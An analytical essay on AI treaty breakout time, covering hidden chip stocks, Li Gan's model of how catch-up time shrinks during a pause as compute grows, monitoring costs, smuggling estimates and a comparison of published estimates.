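A hidden stock of chips can be more dangerous under a treaty that destroys legal chips, even though it would take at least as long to produce superintelligence. Some readers suggested that governments strong enough to enforce the proposed deal could dismantle the chip industry instead. One author replied that this might be as good or better, but raised the case of a secret project with 100,000 chips.

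Under *AI 2040*, a secret project on hidden chips would give its owner little strategic advantage, because other countries would have AI systems as capable as the best humans and hundreds of millions of chips. If those countries had instead destroyed their chips and factories, the same project would be far ahead of anything they could build quickly.

In the author's scenario, governments in 2040 are still arguing over how to restart AI development safely, ten years after the chip industry closed. By then the secret project has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten to a hundred. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years after that.

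This illustration gives the project a much faster pace than the sixfold rule, under which the 14-year project would need about 49 years with a fifth of the chips. A hundredfold improvement in methods would make 100,000 chips as useful for training as 10 million were in 2030, close to the number the leading company had. The author's range implies that methods improve by 26% to 58% a year, so the outcome again depends on how fast they improve. The author did not think it obvious whether dismantling the industry would make secret projects more or less of a threat.

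A middle course would keep some chips but severely restrict their supply, while letting research on algorithms continue. One contributor to the scenario preferred this and thought that in many cases it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Larsen says it would be easier to enforce than the published plan. It would also leave fewer chips for a government to seize if the deal collapsed, a danger that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines. A given hidden stock would be a larger share of the world's computing power than under the published plan, though a much smaller one than if all legal chips were eliminated.

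## Li Gan's 2026 model of a pause during which computing power grows

Breakout time can shrink during a pause even if both sides obey the rules, because a pause on AI development does not by itself stop them from adding chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival states that stop improving their AI systems while their computing power doubles every six months. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to match the leader's paused systems if it broke the agreement on the first day. If it waited two years, it would need less than six months.

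These times are much shorter than the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than ten years for a secret project, mainly because Gan's follower is trying to reach a capability that the leader already has. The follower also uses its whole research programme to break out, whereas the secret project has only hidden chips.

### How a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped

The follower progresses by doing its own research and by picking up ideas that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Gan assumes diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

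Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by:

own research + (*d* × remaining gap)

Here *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d*

In this formula, *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader halts. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, *u* also determines how catch-up time compares with the raw lead:

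catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

Gan takes both times from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The raw lead is six months, the middle of the project's range, and the catch-up time is 12 months. Because the catch-up time is twice the raw lead, *u* must be about 3.9. Diffusion therefore supplies 80% of the follower's progress when the leader halts, and *d* is ln(4.9) ÷ 12, or about 13% a month.

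The table follows this example month by month. It measures the gap in months of progress at the leader's former speed.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed (leader's former speed = 100%) | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes half the gap in under four months and needs another eight for the rest.

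Gan calculates diffusion's share of the follower's progress from the assumed catch-up time, so the share cannot serve as evidence for that time. Nobody has measured this share. It is also sensitive to the raw lead. With the same 12-month catch-up time, it would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

### Why catch-up time shrinks during the pause

For the rest of the paper, Gan uses a fuller model in which the follower's own research speeds up as it gains chips and better AI systems. In this model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

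During the pause, the gap and the initial rate of diffusion stay the same, but the follower gains chips. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns to computing power, so quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed. Since computing power doubles every six months, research speed doubles every twelve. A follower that breaks out after one year does its own research twice as fast as one that breaks out on the first day, and a follower that breaks out after two years does it four times as fast.

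In the simple formula, which is approximate, doubling the follower's own research halves *u* and cuts catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Doubling it again cuts the time to 5.1. Gan's fuller model gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. Catch-up time falls by less than half each year because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, which extra chips do not speed up in this model.

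A detection standard that works on the first day can therefore fail later. If the follower broke out on the first day of the pause and inspectors noticed ten months later, the leader would still have two months to respond. If the breakout came a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors noticed. Governments that watched only the gap in test scores would miss this change, because the gap would look the same throughout the pause.

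More computing power also makes a breakout easier to hide. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a laboratory that normally uses half its computing power to make its models more capable. If it pauses for a year and then restarts, it can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power. After a two-year pause, it would need about 3%. Gan is writing about domestic regulation, but a leading state that restarted in secret would have the same advantage, so inspectors would have to detect a much smaller diversion of chips.

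The follower's strength matters as much as the date. Gan recalculates catch-up time for followers that rely less on diffusion and more on their own chips, all starting six months behind:

| Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of the leader's computing power this implies | Catch-up time at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
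| 27% | 7% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 71% | 50% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power catches up in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because the follower has more chips now than the leader had when making the same progress six months earlier.

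The main example probably makes the follower too weak to represent China. The follower's own research moves at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, while China has recently had about one seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. That ratio falls between the table's second and third rows, which suggests a catch-up time of about eight months at the start of the pause and five months a year later. Chinese research could be slower than that ratio implies if the chips are spread across many companies or are used mostly to serve customers.

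### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan uses catch-up time to work out when the agreement would end, which depends on how long both governments would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. Each government would rather share a pause than race, but would do best by advancing in secret while the other waited. The pause therefore holds only if the risk of being caught makes each government expect to do worse by cheating than by complying.

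To work this out, Gan gives each outcome a score:

| Outcome for a government | Score |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other side restarts its own programme, and the cheater scores 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected score from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as the score for complying.

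Inspectors need to reach that 32% before the follower catches up. If they have half the time, they have to find breakouts at twice the rate, and Gan assumes this takes twice as many points. But neither government will give up more than 1.5 points for monitoring, since that is all it gains by pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Average time for inspectors to find a breakout, at the rate needed | Cost of monitoring to each side |
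|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

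Governments could extend the agreement by making the pause safer. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement required both to do the same safety research and inspectors could check it, catastrophe would be less likely during the pause. Gan estimates that this would raise the score for a shared pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating would become less tempting and monitoring more valuable, so the agreement would last until month 25.5.

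Cheaper monitoring would help more. If it cost half as much, both sides would keep paying for it until catch-up time fell to 3.45 months, and the agreement would last at least until month 31.8. Only about four months of the planned three-year pause would then remain, too little for the follower to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Gan's game no longer applies after that point. In a longer pause, the agreement would end at about month 36 under the same equations.

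If the cost were twice as high, the governments would never sign. The agreement's length also depends on how long the leader needs to restart after inspectors report a breakout. The agreement ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and at month 10.9 if it takes two.

### How far the end date depends on the inputs

Gan says month 18.9 follows from the chosen inputs and is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The model's assumptions about how much the two governments value survival and control of AI are not based on evidence. The main example assumes that each government would end up with half the control after a race. If the leader expected 55% instead, the follower would gain less from the pause and the agreement would end at month 10.8. At 60%, it would end before month three.

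The example also sets a low standard for monitoring. A government that breaks out has a 68% chance of getting away with it, and is deterred only because its average score would be lower if it tried. With a 12-month catch-up time, reaching the 90% detection rate that nuclear inspectors aim for would, by Gan's figures, lower each government's score by about 5.2 points even on the first day, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

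The game also uses different risks from the rest of the model. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% in a race and 10% in a shared pause, while Gan's simulations give 80% for a race and 2.3% for a three-year shared pause. If the game used the simulated figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research would eventually make the threat believable, but the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

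In the simulations, a shared pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27% if it lasts one year, 7% if it lasts two and 2.3% if it lasts three. Much of the benefit comes in the second year, when the agreement in the main example breaks down. These figures assume that the first country to finish development safely also removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause leaves the chance at 79%.

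Changing the speed of AI progress has little effect on when the agreement ends. In an appendix, Gan doubles the takeoff from 18 months to 36. Catch-up time still falls from 12 months to 5.80 over two years, and the agreement ends at month 19.1. The effect is small partly because Gan adjusts the follower so that it still starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. A slower takeoff does make the pause less effective, leaving a 10.3% chance of catastrophe after three years instead of 2.3%.

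The link between computing power and research speed matters more. In Gan's model, ten times as much computing power makes research about 3.2 times faster. Larsen estimates closer to six times faster for the period when AI does much of the research. With Larsen's figure, catch-up time in Gan's model would fall from 12 months to about seven after one year and under four after two years, and the agreement would end soon after its first anniversary.

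### Passing the frozen frontier is not the same as winning

Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. But in the same model, the leader can be passed and still be first to reach the final milestone, AI that outperforms top experts. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full three years before restarting, the leader reaches that milestone at month 39.6, ahead of the follower.

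The follower slows sharply once it is in front, because it has nobody left to copy. Its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level and date. The leader restarts with 64 times the computing power it had when the pause began. Gan acknowledges that a breakout by this follower would not be decisive if winning means reaching the final milestone first. The end date of 18.9 months therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it for military advantage.

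The next table separates the two targets. Gan gives the times for the follower to reach the frozen frontier and for the leader to reach the final milestone. The middle column follows from the same equations and assumes that the leader stays paused.

| Breakout begins | Follower reaches the frozen frontier | Follower reaches AI that outperforms top experts | Leader reaches AI that outperforms top experts |
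|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 months | 48 months | 18 months |
| After 1 year | 8.6 months | 37 months | 11 months |
| After 2 years | 5.7 months | 27 months | 6.5 months |

All the breakout times shrink, but the follower still needs years to reach the higher target, so the leader is the bigger threat for that target. The main example mostly leaves this out, because it assumes the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrank as the leader gained chips, and 12 months of normal progress were enough for a decisive lead, the agreement would end at month 12.4.

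Two equally capable states face the same problem. Either would be ahead as soon as it resumed research, so the outcome depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of normal progress were enough, no agreement would be possible at Gan's monitoring cost. If 12 months were needed, an agreement could again last until month 12.4. The case is relevant to *AI 2040*, whose plan calls for publishing AI research and, according to Forethought, would bring China close to the United States in computing power and algorithms.

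*AI breakout time*, the essay that proposed choosing a breakout time before setting limits, argues that a higher pause threshold leaves less time to stop a cheater because progress towards dangerous AI speeds up along the way. In Gan's inputs, research with the same computing power is likewise ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning. Gan's main example starts the pause at the beginning, when AI has just automated coding. A pause halfway through the takeoff would leave the leader only about three months from the final milestone, even before its computing power had grown.

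### If the agreement also stops chip growth

Gan's proof that catch-up time must eventually shrink to nothing requires the follower's research capacity to keep growing. If neither side added chips or found better methods, catch-up time in the main example would stay at about 15 months throughout the pause. It would be longer than 12 months because the follower would gain no chips while catching up. The pause would then have no end date, since 15 months is well above the critical 6.89 months.

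Gan's growth rate, a doubling every six months or fourfold growth each year, looks too high even without a freeze. Gan cites evidence about the computation used in training runs, which can grow faster than the total number of chips if developers devote more of them to each run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock is growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and projects that this growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build.

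In *AI 2040*, growth slows further. Forethought quotes figures from the scenario's supplement that imply growth of 1.3 to 2 times a year from 2034 to 2040, a period that includes the scenario's five-year pause. The table shows the results of Gan's equations with these rates and the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Catch-up time at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
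|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.6 times (middle of the *AI 2040* range) | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2.25 times | 13 months | 11 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 4 times (Gan) | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 1 month |

If computing power grew 2.25 times a year, catch-up time would take almost three years from the start of the pause to fall to 6.89 months. At 1.6 times a year, it would take just over five years. Under Gan's assumptions, the agreement in *AI 2040* could therefore outlast its planned pause, but only if one side still had a clear lead.

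Freezing the number of chips would not keep catch-up time from shrinking if training methods kept improving. Rahman assumes that they would still improve by 50% a year under MIRI's draft agreement. If this helped research as much as a 50% annual increase in computing power, catch-up time would shrink almost as fast as in the second row. Gan rules out such improvement by assuming that a complying state stops all research on making its AI more capable.

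Only growth in the hidden stock of chips matters for a covert breakout, and that stock could stay fixed if every new chip went to a monitored facility. If the follower in Gan's model were limited to 1.5% of its chips and could add no more, it would need almost three years to reach the frozen frontier, and delaying the breakout would not shorten that time. This assumes that diffusion works equally well for such a small project, which is doubtful, so the real time could be longer. Chip growth would still shorten breakout time after an open withdrawal.

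*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2040*, gives two reasons to let computing power grow anyway: extra chips let developers use safer methods that need more computation, and they make legal progress harder for a secret project to copy. But as the total number of chips grows, inspectors have to account for a larger percentage of them to rule out the same number of hidden ones.

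The essay estimates a chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. The growing stock of computing power is therefore dangerous even if nobody cheats. In Gan's model, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months takes less than four if it begins after a three-year pause. In *AI 2040*, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. Forethought calculates that if the deal failed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could be over in about two weeks.

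The plan would make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would keep its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would keep its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose these data centres. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with this. A country that had just discovered a breakout would have to accept the loss of its own data centres, and the cheater could already have copied its new models elsewhere.

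Forethought therefore leans towards stopping the construction of chips and chip factories first and letting capability rise slowly through better methods. It argues that governments could add chips later if they needed them, but would struggle to give up a huge stock they had already built. But better methods would be more likely to leak to secret projects, and could produce AI systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

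Governments could also lengthen catch-up time by slowing the spread of ideas. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would raise the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity would raise it to only 13.3. Publishing all AI research, as *AI 2040* proposes, would shorten catch-up time. If it doubled the rate of diffusion, catch-up time in the main example would start at about nine months.

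## How the growth of chip stocks since 2023 changes the estimates

The world has more than ten times as much AI computing power as it had at the end of 2023. A state that hid the same share of it today as it could have hidden then would finish a given training run in less than a tenth of the time. But the computing power of the leading legal developers has grown even faster than the world total, so the state's secret project would also fall behind them more quickly.

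### The stock from 2023 to 2026

Chip makers do not publish complete sales figures, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Its quarterly estimates add up to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million a year later. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a 2026 Epoch AI article, puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million.

The 2026 figures in the table are extrapolations. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If sales in every quarter of 2026 were 2.5 times those of a year earlier, the total reached about 45 million H100e by the end of September. This estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports third-quarter shipments of 2 million H100e for Google's chips. That is about a fifth of the extrapolated sales for the quarter, similar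 to Google's share at the end of 2025.

The last column gives the figures AI 2027 published in April 2025.

| Date | World stock from sales data (H100e) | AI 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 4 million |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | 8.5 million |
| March 2025 | 9.6 million | 10 million |
| September 2025 | 16.5 million | – |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 18 million (forecast) |
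| September 2026 | 45 million (extrapolated) | – |
| End of 2026 | 55 million (extrapolated) | 40 million (forecast) |
| End of 2027 | – | 100 million (forecast) |

The two columns differ most for 2023 because AI 2027 includes about 2 million H100e made before that year, most of which Epoch AI's data leave out. By 2025, these older chips make little difference to the totals.

The sales data are also approximate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two. The totals leave out smaller manufacturers and do not subtract retired chips.

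The United States would have 32 million H100e if it held 72% of the September 2026 total, and China would have 4.5 million if it held 10%. Chip Briefing's newsletter *Weekly* quotes a New York Times estimate that Chinese companies had 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025. The later figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what China had bought legally or made itself. Including smuggled chips would bring China's total to about 1.8 million.

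### How the 2025 forecast has held up

AI 2027's forecast has proved slightly too low. It predicted that manufacturers would produce 11 million H100e in 2025, and they sold about 14 million. The fourth-quarter portion of that figure comes from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that lists Nvidia's shipments as 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total. By the extrapolation above, the stock passed 40 million around August 2026, about four months earlier than forecast. It would reach 100 million on schedule even if sales in 2027 were only about 30% higher than in 2026.

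AI 2027 assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that factories would make 1.65 times as many. Together these give growth of 2.2 times a year, compared with the 2.5 times that Epoch AI has since measured. AI 2027 expected the main limits to be the supply of fast memory and the capacity to package it with processors.

In its 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, production would rise from the 60 million H100e forecast for 2027 to about 101 million in 2028. That would bring the total stock to about 200 million at the start of 2029, the figure the group uses in *AI 2040*. The newer scenario therefore looks like a continuation of the 2025 forecast, although sales have since exceeded that forecast. If sales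 kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would instead reach about 360 million by the start of 2029.

China's future share is harder to predict. *AI 2027* projected that it would stay near 12%. The *Compute Forecast* of the Europe 2031 scenario, which builds on newer projections by the AI Futures Project, puts it at 15% by the end of the decade. Fifteen percent of 200 million would be 30 million, close to the 33 million implied by the secret project in *AI 2040*.

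But China could not reach that share with its own chips unless its production improved greatly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. China would have to import most of the chips, legally or illegally.

### Chips missing from official records

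Smuggling gives the best evidence of how many chips can escape official notice. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and several groups have tried to estimate how many arrive anyway.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Part of the evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the estimate through 2025.

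Epoch AI compares both estimates with its own 2026 figures in H100e:

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. On the supply side, it added up the chips named in indictments and news reports, adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, and allowed for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the Chinese market, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each might handle and added chips that buyers had imported directly. This gave 700,000.

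The supply-side result depends mainly on what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Little direct evidence supports that figure, and inspectors searching for a hidden stock would face the same uncertainty.

Evidence from 2026 confirms that chip smuggling is extensive but does little to narrow the range of estimates. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the largest American smuggling case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the gap would correspond to roughly 180,000 H100e.

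C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips. These chips would be poorly suited to a secret project because the records show who probably has them. A state planning to break out would avoid such purchases or remove the records.

A state could also divert chips that were not smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million were on their way to data centres or waiting for installation, and searches based on electricity use would have missed them. Domestic production is another source. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. Four quarters at that rate would come to about 530,000, slightly more than the secret project in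 *AI 2040* has.

Bookkeeping errors can also be larger than a hidden stock of chips. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI overstated the chips in its ownership data by around 1 million H100e, or 5%, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's. A hidden share of 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100e at the time. Inspectors with access to customer records should do better than analysts working from public reports, but they would have to reconcile those records very accurately.

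Location checks could help inspectors track future chips. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a system in which servers at known places exchange signals with a chip to check its location, and inspectors visit when something looks wrong. CSET expects this to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has significant shortcomings. For instance, if a state disconnected a chip, inspectors could tell from the missing signal that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

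### What a hidden share of 1.5% amounts to

The next table shows how long the hidden chips would take to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation if the hidden share stays at the AI Futures Project's 1.5% while the total stock grows. Such a run would use about twice as much compute as the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in 2026 as the largest known.

Applying 1.5% to the whole world is only an illustration, since no single state would control every hidden chip. The last column shows a more realistic case in which China has a tenth of the world's chips and hides 1.5% of its own.

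| World stock (H100e) | Approximate date | 1.5% of the world's chips | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Time with 1.5% of China's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | March 2025 | 150,000 | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 45 million | September 2026 | 675,000 | 43 days | 1.2 years |
| 100 million | End of 2027 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 19 days | 193 days |
| 200 million | Start of 2029 (scenario) | 3 million | 10 days | 96 days |

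Total breakout time, including 90 days of preparation, falls from 283 days with 150,000 chips to 109 days with 1.5 million. Doubling the number of chips to 3 million only reduces it to 100 days.

To keep the run at 193 days, inspectors would have to limit the hidden stock to 150,000 H100e, regardless of how many chips the world had. They would have to account for 98.5% of 10 million chips, 99.85% of 100 million and 99.925% of 200 million. If the computation needed for a given capability also fell threefold each year, better methods would shorten the run about 67-fold between March 2025 and the start of 2029, while the larger stock would shorten it 20-fold.

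A larger hidden stock is easier to find, though electricity use grows more slowly than computing power. AI 2027 estimates that data centres needed about 1 kilowatt per H100e in 2024 and will need 550 watts in 2027. At those rates, 150,000 H100e would draw about 150 megawatts in 2024 and 1.5 million would draw about 825 megawatts in 2027, which is five to six times the electricity for ten times the computing power.

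A state with 660,000 hidden H100e would finish the run in 44 days whether those chips were 3.3% of a world stock of 20 million or 0.33% of one of 200 million. For a fixed training run, the percentage is useful only for estimating the number of hidden chips.

### How hidden chips compare with the legal frontier

The percentage matters more when a secret project is competing with legal developers who are still advancing. If everyone's chip stock doubled, the secret project and its competitors would all finish a given training run in half the time, and their relative strength would stay the same.

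The largest developers have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company, which it assumes will be OpenAI, will have about 20 million by the end of 2027, or a fifth of the world's stock. The table compares OpenAI with a secret project that has 1.5% of the world's chips. The last column uses Larsen's sixfold rule.

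| Date | Hidden chips (H100e) | OpenAI's chips (H100e) | OpenAI's multiple of the hidden stock | Time to match one year of OpenAI's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 103,000 | 384,000 | 3.7 | 2.8 years |
| End of 2025 | 300,000 | 1.74 million | 5.8 | 3.9 years |
| End of 2027 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 20 million | 13 | 7.5 years |

The secret project would have 15 times as many chips at the end of 2027 as at the end of 2024, but would fall behind OpenAI faster. The time estimates are rough, because OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers and research today probably depends less on chips than Larsen's figure implies. The direction of the change is more reliable, if developers keep concentrating computing power as AI 2027 predicts.

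Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while sales of new computing power double every nine months. China's legal projects are struggling to keep up. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A treaty removes this protection if it freezes the legal frontier, because the secret project then has a fixed target and its breakout time depends only on its own computing power and methods. Every year of chip growth before the freeze then shortens breakout time, unless the extra chips are easier for inspectors to find. *AI 2040* allows further progress up to a ceiling, so the target would keep moving until legal developers reached that ceiling.

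### Which published estimates change

Measured lags between countries in AI depend mostly on their relative strength. The world's stock of AI chips has grown more than tenfold since 2023, but this helped both leaders and followers, and Chinese models have remained an average of seven months behind American ones.

MIRI's times depend only on how many chips a cluster has and how large the forbidden run is. Sixteen H100e take just as long to reach 10^24 FLOP in a world with 200 million chips as in one with 10 million. Growth in chip stocks does change how easily someone could assemble such a cluster. Nvidia's B200 provides about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so six or seven of them reach MIRI's limit. AI 2027 projects that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will provide six times the computing power of an H100, which would bring the number down to three, few enough to fit in a single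 small machine.

According to the extrapolation, the world's chip stock passed 30 million H100e, the amount Shavit assumed, in the second quarter of 2026. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be needed. The current stock would require about 350, and a stock of 200 million H100e would require around 1,550.

The US chip stock has also grown faster than Berg and Ho projected. They expected it to reach 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. If the United States has 72% of the extrapolated stock, it reached that number around the middle of 2026, about a year and a half early. This is partly because Berg and Ho extended only Nvidia's sales, while Epoch AI's total also includes chips from Google, Amazon and others.

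The AI Futures Project's estimate for a secret project depends on both the absolute and the relative number of chips. The breakout time of about 14 years assumes 500,000 hidden H100e out of a world stock of 200 million. If China's share and the hidden 1.5% stayed the same, the number of hidden chips would change in proportion to the world's stock. With 100 million H100e in the world, the secret project would have 250,000, and by the sixfold rule the same research would take about 24 years. With 360 million, which the world would reach by the start of 2029 if recent growth continued, the project would have 900,000 and need about nine years.

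A secret project that took nine years from early 2030 would finish in 2039, before the scenario's legal developers expect to be ready for superintelligence. So if chip sales keep growing at their recent rate, the secret project could finish first unless the search found more than 98.5% of China's chips. This is the most important change the newer sales figures make to a published estimate, although it assumes China could buy or make its full share of the extra chips.

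Gan's results depend on growth in the follower's research capacity during the pause, so the initial size of the chip stock matters less than how fast it grows afterwards.

Epoch AI also raised its estimate of China's stock by more than half at the end of April 2026, when it added its new estimate of smuggled chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from earlier that month, had left out smuggled chips and judged that they were unlikely to add up to the millions China would need to come close to the largest American companies. That judgment still holds, because 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of the world's stock.

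## Why the estimates range from months to more than a decade

The published figures run from about two weeks to more than a decade, but few of them time the same thing.

| Estimate | Regime | Starting point | Target capability | Chips assumed (H100e) | Research progress | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | None | Chinese models of the day | Matching US models | Whatever Chinese companies have | Own research and copying | 7 months on average | Measured raw lead |
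| *How to pace the US frontier*, August 2026 | US halts alone | 4–8 months behind | Frozen US frontier | China's stock | Own research and copying | About a year | Judgement |
| Gan, 2026 | Pause while chip stocks grow | 6 months behind | Frozen frontier | Doubling every six months | Own research and copying | 12 months, under 6 after two years | Calculation from judged inputs |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training cap and monitored facilities | No model | Run of 10^24 FLOP | 16 | None | 2 years | Calculation |
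| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Only the US and China pause | Next-best developer | Paused frontier | Not stated | Not stated | A couple of years | Judgement |
| *AI breakout time*, September 2026 | Caps on models and chips | Best permitted model | Self-improving AI, or AI that enables biological attacks | To be chosen | Not modelled | 2–3 years | Design target |
| MIRI, 2025 | Chips and chip factories destroyed | No chip industry | Superintelligence | None at first | Methods do not improve | A decade or more | Judgement |
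| *Covert AI Projects*, July 2026 | Monitored facilities | About a year of the leader's work left | Superintelligence | 500,000, hidden | Slower with fewer chips | About 14 years | Simulation |
| Forethought, 2026 | Deal collapses in 2033 | Models of 2033 | End of a takeoff | About 100 times the 2030 stock | Faster with more chips | About two weeks | Calculation |

Estimates for catching up to an existing AI frontier are a couple of years at most. The estimates of a decade or more are for a state with few or no chips to build superintelligence.

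### The same chips, different targets

The AI Futures Project assumes a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalent chips. At 40% utilisation, these chips would finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 58 days, but the AI Futures Project expects the secret project to need more than ten years to produce superintelligence with them.

| Target | Time with 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 83 minutes |
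| 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP (Kimi K2.5) | 8 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 58 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 19 months |
| 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 6.3 years |
| Superintelligence, including the research | About 14 years |

Both figures can be right because the 58-day figure does not include research time. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Kokotajlo as saying there might be several paradigm shifts before superintelligence, each with several training runs.

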